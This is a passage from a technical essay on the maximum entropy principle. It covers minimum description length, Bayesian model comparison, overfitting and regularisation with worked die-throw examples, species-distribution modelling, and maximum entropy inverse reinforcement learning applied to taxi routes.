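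The rule is therefore useful for comparing sets of the same size. In brain scans of 100 people, Carcamo and colleagues report that a well-chosen tenth of the measured covariances (which describe how the activity of two regions varies together) captured over 90% of the information in the full set. But the researchers had to decide how many covariances to use. To make that decision by the same standard, we need to add a penalty for each constraint.

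### Sixty throws of a die

Suppose 60 throws of a die give 4 ones, 5 twos, 7 threes, 10 fours, 14 fives and 20 sixes. We could ignore these counts and assume the die is fair. We could constrain only the average, which is 265/60, or about 4.42. Or we could constrain the frequency of every face, which takes five parameters.

Li and Vitanyi cite Rissanen's result that, for large n, describing a hypothesis with k parameters fitted to n observations takes about (k/2) ln n nats. The observations determine each parameter only to within an error proportional to 1/√n, so there is no point in stating it more precisely. The number of values worth distinguishing therefore grows in proportion to √n, and specifying one of them takes about ½ ln n nats. For 60 throws, that is 2.05 nats per parameter.

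Without constraints, the log loss is 60 ln 6, or 107.5 nats. Constraining the average gives θ = 0.336 and lowers the log loss to 98.6 nats. The expected counts are then 3.7, 5.2, 7.2, 10.1, 14.1 and 19.7, very close to the observed counts. Constraining all the frequencies reproduces the counts exactly, but it lowers the log loss by only another 0.02 nats, far less than the penalty of 8.2 nats for the four extra parameters.

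| Constraints | Parameters | Log loss | Total with (k/2) ln 60 | Total with exact complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 107.5 |
| Average roll | 1 | 98.6 | 100.6 | 101.5 |
| All frequencies | 5 | 98.6 | 108.8 | 107.5 |

Constraining only the average gives the shortest total description, which balances simplicity against fit. Minimax entropy minimises only the log loss, so it would lead to constraining all the frequencies. Maximising entropy over the choice of constraints as well would lead to no constraints, because the fair die has the highest entropy of all.

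The last column uses a more exact charge, the normalised maximum likelihood that Pandey and Dukkipati apply to maximum entropy models. For a sample x of n outcomes, the total description length is

n·H(p*ₓ) + log Σ exp(−n·H(p*_y))

Here p*ₓ is the maximum entropy distribution for the averages found in x. The first term is the log loss. The sum runs over every possible sample y of n outcomes, each with its own maximum entropy distribution p*_y. Each term in the sum is the probability the model gives y when its weights are chosen after seeing y. The fair die has no weights, so these probabilities sum to 1 and the complexity penalty, which is the log of the sum, is zero. A model that can adapt to many samples has a larger sum and so a larger penalty. This is how refined versions of MDL can treat Stevens's law as more complex than Fechner's, although each has two parameters.

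For the 60 throws, the exact penalty is 2.9 nats for the average and 8.9 for all the frequencies. The average still scores best, by about 6 nats. The other two are now nearly tied, whereas the simpler penalty put the full set of frequencies 1.3 nats behind. The simpler penalty omits terms that don't grow with n, which still matter with only 60 throws.

Pandey and Dukkipati show that minimax entropy is the special case in which all the models have the same complexity, so the penalty for complexity makes no difference. They applied the full formula to gene activity in 38 patients with one of two types of leukaemia. For each gene, they used it to decide how many constraints to impose, choosing from the averages of the activity, its square, its cube and so on. Encoding the patients' diagnoses took 24.99 nats without the gene data and 8.35 with the most informative gene.

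Rissanen's *Stochastic Complexity and the Maximum Entropy Principle* presents his shortest-code method as a generalisation of maximum entropy that can also choose the constraints or their number. This suggests that maximum entropy finds the best code once the constraints are fixed, and that the preference for simplicity comes in at the next step, when we choose between sets of constraints and penalise larger ones.

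The strength of this preference should depend on the amount of data. If the die kept the same proportions, the log loss saved by using all the frequencies would grow in proportion to the number of throws, while the complexity penalty would grow only logarithmically. Under the simple penalty, using all the frequencies would become better than using only the average after about 63,000 throws. Grünwald accordingly defends MDL as a strategy of choosing simple models when samples are small. This defence doesn't require Swinburne's view that simple theories are more likely to be true.

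### Averaging over a model's parameters

Bayesian statistics has its own form of Occam's razor. To compare two models, a Bayesian computes each one's marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gave to the data, averaged over its parameter values and weighted by how plausible these were beforehand. A flexible model can fit many possible samples, but since its probabilities must sum to 1, it can't give a high probability to all of them. If a simpler model spreads its probability over fewer samples and the observed data are among them, it usually has the higher marginal likelihood, without any explicit bonus for simplicity.

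Fowlie works this out for the falling ball, comparing the quadratic law with a law that has an additional cubic term. Four measurements favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120, and the third measurement alone contributes a factor of 18. The first two measurements roughly determine the quadratic law's two unknowns, so it makes a sharp prediction for the third. The cubic law still has an undetermined unknown, so it spreads its probability over a wide range of values.

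Maximum entropy uses the single set of weights that fits the constraints. Because it doesn't average over the alternatives, it doesn't penalize a model for the other samples it could have fitted. In 1979, Jaynes himself explained Occam's razor through Bayes's theorem.

We can still apply the Bayesian razor to maximum entropy models if we add a prior for the weights. For the 60 throws, suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The model based on the average then does best again, with the lowest negative log marginal likelihood, 100.8 nats. The model with all the frequencies comes to 105.4 if we treat every set of chances for the six faces as equally probable, and the fair die stays at 107.5.

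But the size of the penalty depends on the prior. If all values of θ between −1,000 and 1,000 were equally likely beforehand, the model based on the average would come to 107.7 nats, slightly worse than the fair die. Nobody would choose this prior on reflection, because a weight of 10 already makes each face 22,000 times as probable as the one below. Fowlie finds a similar effect for the ball. If we were confident beforehand that any cubic term was tiny, the two laws would make almost the same predictions, and the data would hardly favour the simpler one.

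MDL and the Bayesian razor are closely related. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, treat the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood as one of several code lengths that MDL allows. For a coin with an unknown bias, they note that as the sample grows, normalised maximum likelihood becomes nearly indistinguishable from Bayesian averaging with the Jeffreys prior.

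Balasubramanian, in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, shows that both methods approximate the same quantity, the average of exp(−n·D(t‖p_θ)) over the whole model, where t is the true distribution and the p_θ are the model's members. This average is large when a good share of the members are close to t, so a model gains little from coming close at one isolated parameter setting. Balasubramanian averages with Jeffreys's prior, which gives the same result however we parameterize the model.

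That removes one arbitrary choice, but a standard prior also leaves out what we know about the particular case. Fowlie points out that a cubic term could represent a slow change in the strength of gravity, which we would expect to be very small, or the fluttering of a falling sheet of paper, which could be large. The appropriate penalty for the extra term therefore differs between the two cases, even though the equation is the same.

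## Does maximum entropy prevent overfitting?

In a LessWrong discussion, *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, one commenter objects that the principle has no built-in protection against overfitting, so anyone who measures thousands of statistics on a few hundred data points and imposes them all as constraints will overfit. Another replies that it is "the exactly non-overfitting principle" for people who use only statistics they really know. The reply is correct if the stated expected values are true, but people usually have only sample averages, and for those the objection is correct.

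### When the constraints are true

Suppose we know the true expected values of some features. By the worst-case result, the maximum entropy distribution p* then has an average log loss of exactly H(p*), so we know in advance how well it will predict new data.

Adding true constraints, however many, doesn't make the predictions worse either. Each one lowers H(p*) or leaves it unchanged, and the loss on new data falls by the same amount.

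Maximum entropy does prevent overfitting if the constraints are facts about the whole population, because there is then no sampling noise for the distribution to fit.

### Where the constraints come from

People rarely know an expected value. They have a sample, so they use its average instead. Let F be the sample averages of the features and T their true expected values. The fitted distribution has an average log loss of log Z(θ) − θ·F on the sample and log Z(θ) − θ·T on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference:

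θ·(F − T) = Σ θₖ(Fₖ − Tₖ)

Each feature's contribution to the gap is its weight times the error in its sample average. The errors can be positive or negative, but each one shifts the feature's weight in the same direction. For example, a feature whose sample average is too high by chance also gets too high a weight. The gap is therefore positive on average.

Physicists could ignore this problem. The error in an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, so for a gas of 10²² molecules it is around one part in 10¹¹. With a few dozen observations, the error can be large.

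The maximum entropy principle requires constraints on probabilities, but in practice people have data, so they need a further rule to turn the data into constraints. The usual rule sets each expected value equal to the sample average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), Uffink points out that other rules are possible and lead to very different probabilities. He also finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory.

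Jaynes gave that argument in "Where do we stand on maximum entropy?", from 1978. As Caticha describes it, Jaynes combined maximum entropy with maximum likelihood and concluded that we are always justified in equating the two averages. Within the exponential family, the weights that make the sample most probable are indeed the ones that reproduce its averages. But Caticha calls the conclusion "doubly wrong". We need a reason to think that the chosen feature is the relevant one, and we also need to allow for what we believed about its weight beforehand. With N observations and a prior density π(θ) for a single weight, the most probable weight satisfies

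expected value of f = F + (1/N) · d log π(θ)/dθ

Suppose ten throws of a die average 4.5, and our prior for θ is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The last term is then negative, and the fitted average is about 4.03. With 1,000 throws and the same observed average, it would be 4.49. Jaynes's rule leaves out this term. The omission does little harm in a large sample but matters a good deal in a small one.

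Jaynes knew that averages from data are uncertain. Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, report that he considered three responses: treat the averages as exact, carry their uncertainty through to the solution, or add a constraint on their variance. He dismissed the second as ad hoc, but Cheeseman and Stutz defend it. They reject the third because a constraint must apply to the probabilities of the outcomes, and this one would apply to the value of another constraint.

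Cheeseman and Stutz give the stated average a probability distribution of its own, and each possible average leads to a different maximum entropy solution. Suppose 20 throws of a three-sided die average 2.5. The typical sampling error of such an average is about 0.155. Lowering the average by that amount gives a three a probability of 0.52, and raising it gives 0.72, while treating 2.5 as exact gives 0.616. The range is useful, but someone who only wants to bet on the next throw would average over it and get roughly 0.62, almost the original number. Cheeseman and Stutz also warn that their method still assumes the list of constraints is complete.

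A more basic difficulty arises when we have the whole sample. We then know the average of x, but also the averages of x², x³ and every other function of x, and Caticha asks which of them we should impose. He answers that the method cannot work from data alone. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* contrasts this with physics, where the scientist has a few bulk measurements and no record of individual molecules. The statistician has every observation, and using all of that information as constraints just reproduces the sample. Keeping only a few averages assumes that the rest of the sample is irrelevant, which may be a good modelling choice but isn't required by logic.

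The same notebook calls the usual constraint rule "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory". That seems too harsh for large samples, where the law of large numbers makes sample averages and expected values nearly equal. For small samples, treating the sample averages as exact expected values is hard to defend.

### Ten throws without a six

Suppose we throw a fair die ten times and get each face from one to five twice and no sixes. We use one feature per face, equal to 1 when that face comes up and 0 otherwise, and require each feature's expected value to equal its sample average. The only distribution that meets these constraints gives probability 0.2 to each of the first five faces and zero to the sixth, so the log loss is infinite the first time a six appears.

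Nor is the sample a freak. A fair die leaves at least one face unseen in ten throws about 73% of the time.

Maximising entropy can't help here, because only one distribution satisfies the constraints. By the duality, maximum likelihood with one weight per face also reproduces the sample frequencies. The weight on the six then has to fall without limit. Since the error in that feature's average is −1/6, the generalisation gap also grows without limit.

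Dudík and colleagues ran into this problem when they used maximum entropy to map where birds live. They write that, unsurprisingly, it "can severely overfit training data" if the constraints are sample averages, especially with very many features. Their most flexible features were thresholds, such as whether a place is above a certain elevation, and they allowed every possible threshold.

Suppose a bird is sighted three times, at 210, 340 and 900 metres. A third of the sightings are above 340 metres, and a third are above 899 metres. If a distribution has to match both averages exactly, it gives zero probability to the bird living between 340 and 899 metres. With thresholds at every height, all the probability falls on the three elevations in the sample.

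One remedy is to use fewer features. The ten throws average 3.0, and if we constrain only that average, a six gets a probability of 0.103. The log loss on a fair die is then 1.836 nats, compared with the ideal of 1.792. But this relies on choosing the right features, which is the problem minimum description length tries to solve. The alternative is to keep all the features and match their averages only approximately.

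### Loosening the constraints

Suppose we allow the expected value of each feature to differ from its sample average by up to 0.1. Each of the first five faces can then have any probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and the six can have any probability up to 0.1. The most even distribution within these limits assigns the maximum of 0.10 to the six and 0.18 to each of the other faces. On a fair die, its average log loss is 1.813 nats, only 0.021 above the ideal.

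The margin has a cost if the sample was right. The table compares different margins for a fair die and for a die that really never shows a six but is otherwise fair:

| Margin | Probability given to a six | Log loss, fair die | Log loss, die with no six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 1.609 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.010 | 1.630 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.883 | 1.661 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.813 | 1.715 |
| 0.167 or more | 0.167 | 1.792 | 1.792 |

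With a margin of a sixth or more, the constraints have no effect, so the answer is the fair die and any information about sixes from the ten throws is ignored. Even a small margin removes the infinite loss.

Margins of this kind are also called box constraints, because with several features the allowed expected values fill a box around the sample averages. Dudík and colleagues credit Kazama and Tsujii with showing in 2003 that they are equivalent to a standard form of regularisation. Instead of maximising entropy within the box, we can search the exponential family for the weights that minimise

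log Z(θ) − θ·F + Σ βₖ|θₖ|

where βₖ is the margin for feature k. The first two terms are the log loss on the sample. The last is an ℓ1 penalty, meaning that it grows with the absolute size of each weight. Statisticians use the same penalty in regression under the name of the lasso.

To see why the two problems have the same answer, take any distribution p inside the box, with expected values Eₖ. The identity behind the original duality becomes

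log Z(θ) − θ·F + Σ βₖ|θₖ| = H(p) + D(p‖q_θ) + Σ [βₖ|θₖ| − θₖ(Fₖ − Eₖ)]

Since Fₖ and Eₖ differ by at most βₖ, no term in the last sum can be negative. The penalised loss is therefore at least as large as the entropy of any distribution in the box. The two are equal when p and q_θ are the same distribution and every term in the sum is zero. A feature's term is zero when its weight is zero or when its expected value is at the edge of its margin, on the side that makes the weight smaller.

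In the example with a margin of 0.1, only the six is at the edge of its margin. Its weight is −0.588, and the other five weights are zero. The log loss on the sample is 1.715 nats and the penalty is 0.059. Their sum, 1.774, is the entropy of the solution. The ℓ1 penalty typically sets many weights to exactly zero, because a feature needs no weight if its average already falls within its margin.

We can also replace the hard limits with a gradual penalty by subtracting Σ(Fₖ − Eₖ)²/(2α) from the entropy. A larger α penalizes differences less. In the dual problem, this adds (α/2)Σθₖ² to the log loss. Dudík and colleagues credit the link to Chen and Rosenfeld in 2000 and to Lebanon and Lafferty in 2001.

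The squared penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. If we believe beforehand that each weight comes from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the most probable weights after m observations minimise the log loss plus this penalty, with α = 1/(mσ²). At the solution, each expected value differs from its sample average by αθₖ, which is Caticha's correction for a Gaussian prior. The ℓ1 penalty likewise corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

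For the ten throws, a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives the six a probability of 0.075 and each other face 0.185. The log loss on a fair die is 1.838 nats. All six weights are now nonzero, at 0.15 for each face in the sample and −0.75 for the six.

### How much the penalty guarantees

The generalisation gap for any weights θ is θ·(F − T). If every sample average in F is within β of its true value in T, the gap is at most β‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ1 penalty equals this bound when all the margins equal β, so in effect it penalises each set of weights by the largest gap it could have.

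Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the penalised loss, and θ* any other weights, such as the ones that would predict new data best. The true loss of θ̂ is at most its penalised loss on the sample, which is at most the penalised loss of θ* because θ̂ minimises it. The penalised loss of θ* is at most its true loss plus 2β‖θ*‖₁, because its sample loss can exceed its true loss by up to β‖θ*‖₁ and the penalty adds another β‖θ*‖₁.

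It remains to choose a β large enough to cover the sampling errors. For a feature that takes values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability of an error larger than β in m independent observations at no more than 2exp(−2β²m). Dudík and colleagues choose β so that this is δ/n for each of n features. The chance that any of the averages misses by more is then at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

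true loss of θ̂ ≤ true loss of θ* + ‖θ*‖₁ · √(2 ln(2n/δ) / m)

The extra loss is therefore of order ‖θ*‖₁·√(ln n / m). It is larger if the best distribution needs large weights, and it halves when the sample quadruples. The number of features matters little because only its logarithm enters the bound. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.129 for 100 features and 0.161 for 10,000. Dudík and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite sets of yes-or-no features, provided the sets are not too complex. This bound covers the thresholds that caused trouble with exact constraints.

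They also compare this with an ℓ2 penalty, which penalizes the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If only a few of the n features matter, adding irrelevant ones can make the guarantee for the ℓ2 penalty worse in proportion to √n, while the guarantee for the ℓ1 penalty worsens only in proportion to √(ln n). They note that the ℓ2 penalty may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests.

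The bound compares θ̂ only with other members of the same exponential family. If the features leave out something important, even the best member predicts badly. The recommended margins can also be very wide. For ten throws with six features and δ = 0.05, β is 0.52, which makes the estimate a fair die for almost any result. Reducing β to the 0.1 used above would take about 274 throws.

### Predicting where birds live

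Dudík and colleagues tested the ℓ1 penalty on records from the North American Breeding Bird Survey. They chose four species with different numbers of sightings: Hutton's vireo (198), the blue-headed vireo (973), the yellow-throated vireo (1,611) and the loggerhead shrike (1,850). They divided the continent into a grid and estimated the probability that a sighting would fall in each of the 58,065 cells with complete environmental data. The data covered elevation, slope, the direction the slope faces, annual rainfall, the number of wet days, average temperature and temperature range.

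For each species they split the sightings into two halves, fitted the model to all or part of one half, and measured log loss on the other. They did this for ten random splits. The simplest models constrained only the averages of the seven environmental variables. Others also constrained the averages of the variables' squares, and then of the products of pairs of variables. The most flexible models used thresholds instead, with up to 58,064 for each variable, or more than 400,000 in all.

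The researchers set each margin to β₀ standard errors. The standard error is the feature's standard deviation in the sample divided by √m, and it is the usual estimate of how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. They used β₀ = 1 for the threshold models and 0.1 for the rest.

With these margins, predictions improved as the number of sightings grew, most of all for the threshold models, which would have overfit severely under exact constraints even with large samples. For the threshold models, the best β₀ was close to 1 across all four species, especially with more data. The best margin was therefore about the size of the expected error in the averages, which is good evidence that treating those averages as exact causes the overfitting.

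For the models with squares and products, the best β₀ varied between species and sample sizes, and regularisation helped less as the samples grew. At β₀ = 0.1, the models with squares overfitted heavily on the smallest samples of blue-headed vireos and loggerhead shrikes, with or without the products. The researchers thought a stronger penalty, meaning a larger β₀, would have helped.

The fitted weights for the yellow-throated vireo show the same pattern. With thresholds and β₀ = 0.01, the model had many narrow peaks, each capturing a single sighting. Raising β₀ to 1 removed them all. The direction a slope faces then had no effect on the prediction, as in the much simpler model that used only averages and squares.

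The scores may slightly overstate the method's performance, since the researchers justified their choice of β₀ by how different values performed in the same experiments. They also assumed that the survey covered the continent without serious bias. People see more birds near towns and roads, and allowing a margin for chance errors doesn't correct that bias, even in a large sample. In a separate 2006 study, Elith and colleagues compared twelve methods for predicting where species live and found maximum entropy among the best, but they tested the version with the ℓ1 penalty.

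A margin based on the sample standard error can be zero when it is most needed. In the ten throws, the feature for a six was zero every time, so its sample standard deviation and its margin are both zero, and a six again gets probability zero. The theory of Dudík and colleagues suggests using a value slightly larger than the sample variance, which would avoid this.

### The margin and the entropy

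Dudík and colleagues list feature selection, regularisation, discounting and priors as measures needed to prevent overfitting when there are many features. The protection then comes from additions to the principle. Caticha would say that the original mistake was to misuse the principle by treating sample averages as expected values. A defender can go further and argue that if we know from a sample only that an expected value lies within some range, maximising entropy within that range is exactly what Jaynes recommended.

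Maximising entropy does help to prevent overfitting. In the ten throws with a margin of 0.1, the distribution 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 is also within the limits, and it has an infinite loss when a six appears. The margin allows a positive probability for the six, but we need a preference for even distributions to ensure that it gets one. Shannon's entropy isn't the only measure that provides this preference. Minimising the sum of squared probabilities within the same limits also gives 0.10 for the six and 0.18 for each of the other faces.

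It is harder for the defender to explain how we know the range. Ten throws don't establish that the probability of a six is at most 0.1, and that claim is false for a fair die. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range that is very likely to contain the truth, but someone has to choose how likely, and the range may be too wide to be useful. In the bird study, the researchers found good margins by trying several. The squared penalty doesn't specify a range.

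A Bayesian would put these choices into a prior that favours high entropy, as in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024). On that view, the loosened rule protects against overfitting because the prior gives more weight to fairly even distributions, so it takes a good deal of data to move the estimate far from even. If we had reason to think somebody had removed the six from the die, a different prior would give better predictions.

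## Ziebart's maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The maximum entropy principle can select a distribution over a driver's paths only if something constrains that distribution. Ziebart and colleagues took their constraints from a 2004 algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, who had found that a learner can do as well as a demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wants.

### Matching feature counts

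If the reward of a path is θ·f(path), the expected reward of a policy is θ·μ, where μ lists the policy's expected feature counts, such as the average miles of motorway and the average number of left turns per trip. A learner whose policy has the same μ as the driver's therefore gets the same expected reward, whatever θ is. If the two lists differ by a distance of at most ε, the expected rewards differ by at most ε, because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1.

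Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is no more than ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's counts. The learner follows a mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of a trip and using it for the whole trip.

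One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible. The demonstrator was in a collision about 12% of the time, and the learned policy about 13%. Their lane use matched less closely, as the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the true reward, since their guarantee depends only on the counts.

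But very different behaviour can produce the same counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, which goes round in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses all 12 bridges.

Mixing optimal policies can also give zero probability to what the driver did. Suppose four routes to work have zero, one, two and three left turns, left turns are the only feature, and the driver always takes the route with one. Any negative weight makes the route with no left turns optimal, and any positive weight makes the route with three optimal. A mixture that takes the route with none two-thirds of the time and the route with three one-third of the time matches the driver's average of one left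 turn per trip, but never uses the driver's route.

### Requiring a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, dealt with the ambiguity by selecting a single reward. Their method looks for the weights with the smallest sum of squares for which each demonstrated path has a higher reward than every alternative by a margin. The margin is wider for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration, for instance by passing through more places that the demonstrator avoided. There may be no weights that meet all these conditions, so the method allows violations but penalizes them.

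The method takes little computation because it needs only a program that finds the best path for given weights, and fast ones already exist. Ratliff and colleagues trained it on example paths in one region of a map and tested it in another. One example produced a planner that kept to the roads, and a different example produced one that stayed out of sight.

Maximum margin planning has trouble with inconsistent demonstrators. If a commuter takes route X on six days and route Y on four, the method requires X to score higher than Y by a margin on six days and lower by the same margin on the other four. Favouring X gives the smallest total penalty, so the planner predicts X every day. Ziebart and colleagues expect such cases to be frequent, either because people choose imperfectly or because the features miss something that matters to them.

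Drivers seem to be inconsistent. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route was the favourite of more than eight students, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice with conditions such as rush hour or snow. Features for traffic and time of day can explain only some of this variation.

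### The highest-entropy distribution over paths

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's constraint but applied it to a probability distribution over paths. If f̃ is the list of average feature counts in the observed trips, the distribution must satisfy

Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃

Of all the distributions that do, they choose the one with the highest entropy. On roads where each turn always leads to the same place, a driver's choices fully determine the path. The problem is then the same as for Jaynes's die, with paths in place of faces, and it has the same kind of solution:

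P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

For the die, θ was just a multiplier that enforced the average. Here θ·f(path) has the same form as the total reward of a path, so Ziebart and colleagues interpret the multipliers as the driver's reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.72) times as probable. A bad route is unlikely but never impossible. (If actions can have random outcomes, this formula needs changes, and the 2008 paper uses an approximation.)

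The table shows three distributions over the four routes to work. All of them average one left turn per trip:

| | No left turns | One | Two | Three | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of optimal policies | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.637 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.421 | 0.277 | 0.182 | 0.120 | 1.284 |

The maximum entropy solution has a weight of −0.42 per left turn. A weight of zero, which is always a possible answer if we assume the driver is optimal, would predict an average of 1.5 left turns, and doubling the weight would predict 0.62. The size of the weights is therefore meaningful in this model, because it determines how reliably the driver takes the better route. The model can also account for the commuter who takes X on 60% of days and Y on 40%, if some feature distinguishes the two routes. It matches the split by making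 the reward of X higher by 0.405, the logarithm of 60/40.

But the driver actually took the same route every day, as in the first row of the table. The feature's average could be the same for a driver who used all four routes, so maximum entropy gives this driver's route a probability of only 0.277.

Since the counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here. Whatever the driver's true weights are, the learned distribution has the same expected reward as the driver's trips, provided that the features include everything the driver cares about and f̃ gives the driver's true averages. The guarantee holds only if routes are drawn at random from the distribution, so it doesn't cover somebody who always takes the most probable route, which in this example would mean making no left turns.

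### Finding the weights

By the duality with maximum likelihood, the right weights are also those that make the observed trips most probable. As with the die, the slope for each weight is the difference between an observed and an expected average. If L(θ) is the average log probability of the trips, the list of all these slopes, called the gradient, is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The weight on left turns should fall if the model predicts too many of them and rise if it predicts too few. Every local maximum of L is a global maximum, so a computer can start from any weights and keep adjusting them until the predicted counts match the observed ones.

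The expected counts are hard to compute because there are too many paths to list. Even a grid of 20 by 20 city blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by working through the network twice, once backward from the destination and once forward from the start.

In a small example network, a driver at A can take a two-mile road straight to B or a one-mile road to a junction J. Two roads lead from J to B, one a mile long and the other two miles. Distance is the only feature, and its weight is currently −1 per mile.

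The backward pass gives each place a number Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from there to the destination. At B there is nothing left to drive, so Z(B) = 1. For any other place, we take each road that leaves it, multiply exp(reward of the road) by the Z of the place where the road ends, and add up the results:

Z(J) = e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 0.503

Z(A) = e⁻¹ × 0.503 + e⁻² = 0.320

The probability of taking a road is that road's share of the sum. At A, the road to J contributes 0.185 of the 0.320, so the driver takes it with probability 0.578. At J, the driver takes the shorter road with probability 0.731.

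The forward pass starts from A with probability 1 and applies these choices. The driver uses the road to J with probability 0.578, the short road from J with 0.422, the long road from J with 0.155 and the direct road with 0.422. Multiplying each probability by the length of its road and adding the results gives an expected distance of 2.155 miles.

Suppose the observed trips average 2.1 miles. The model's expected distance is 0.055 miles too high, so the weight should be lower. After further rounds, the weight settles at about −1.504, where the three-mile route has a probability of 0.1 and the other two have 0.45 each.

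For the grid of 138 billion routes, each pass visits only 441 junctions. A real road network has loops, so the computer repeats the backward calculation a fixed number of times, which limits the length of the paths it includes. Without a limit, the sum can be infinite even if every road carries a penalty. If every junction had three onward roads, each with a penalty of one unit, an extra step would triple the number of paths but divide the weight of each by only 2.72. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the sum is finite at the weights that maximise entropy if all the demonstrated trips reach their destination in a finite number of steps. To save time and limit loops, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths in their experiments.

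The algorithm printed in the 2008 conference paper is less reliable than the idea behind it. It starts the backward pass with Z = 1 at every place, so it includes paths that stop anywhere. The version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* starts with 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere, as in the example above. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proves that the printed algorithm can compute the wrong expected counts when actions have random outcomes, and reports that Ziebart confirmed the algorithm was approximate.

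They also tested it on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, where the road network was deterministic. It predicted routes about as badly as random weights did, and far worse than choosing the shortest route. An exact algorithm for the same model did better than the shortest route, so the poor predictions came from the computation, not from the maximum entropy distribution itself.

### Three routes and label bias

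Earlier models had already made drivers' choices partly random, but at each junction separately. In these models, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward of taking that action and then following the best path to the destination. An agent that chooses actions this way is called Boltzmann-rational.

Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three routes from A to B that all have the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 start on the same road and separate later, while route 3 uses a different road from the start. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives each of the two roads at A 50%, because the best path along each is equally good. Routes 1 and 2 split their road's half and get 25% each. A driver returning from B to A meets the junctions in a different order, so the action-based model gives the same three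 routes different probabilities.

This effect is known as label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. A path competes only with the alternatives at each junction, and not with paths that branched off earlier. Paths through parts of the map with many branches therefore get too little probability. As a result, the best path may not be the most probable. If routes 1 and 2 have a reward of −1 and route 3 has −1.2, the two models give these probabilities:

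| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 |
| Action-based | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.450 |

In the action-based model, the worst route is the most probable. The models differ because a road's value depends only on its best continuation in the action-based model, but on the sum of all its continuations in the maximum entropy model. With equal rewards, the road shared by routes 1 and 2 therefore gets twice the weight of a road that belongs to only one route.

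Whether it should count double depends on how much the routes differ. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver who is indifferent between the two main roads would probably take each road about half the time, as the action-based model predicts. Maximum entropy gives two thirds to the road with the park, because its prediction again depends on how finely we list the routes. Ziebart and colleagues' criticism of the action-based model is convincing when the routes are real alternatives, but much less so when they are small variations on one route.

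Maximum entropy also has a computational advantage. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note that a search for the best weights can get stuck at a local maximum in the action-based model, but not in their maximum entropy model.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

To test the method, the researchers gave GPS loggers to 25 taxi drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Over 12 weeks, the loggers recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers fitted the readings to their model of the road network and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used 20% of the remaining trips for training and the other 80%, or 7,403 trips, for testing.

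They fitted one set of weights for the 22 features to all the drivers together, assuming that the weights don't depend on the destination.

The models had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and destination. The researchers compared maximum entropy with margin planning, the action-based model and a simple rule that picks the fastest route based on each road's speed. They used the action-based model in two ways, predicting either its most probable path or the path that scores best under its learned weights.

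| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

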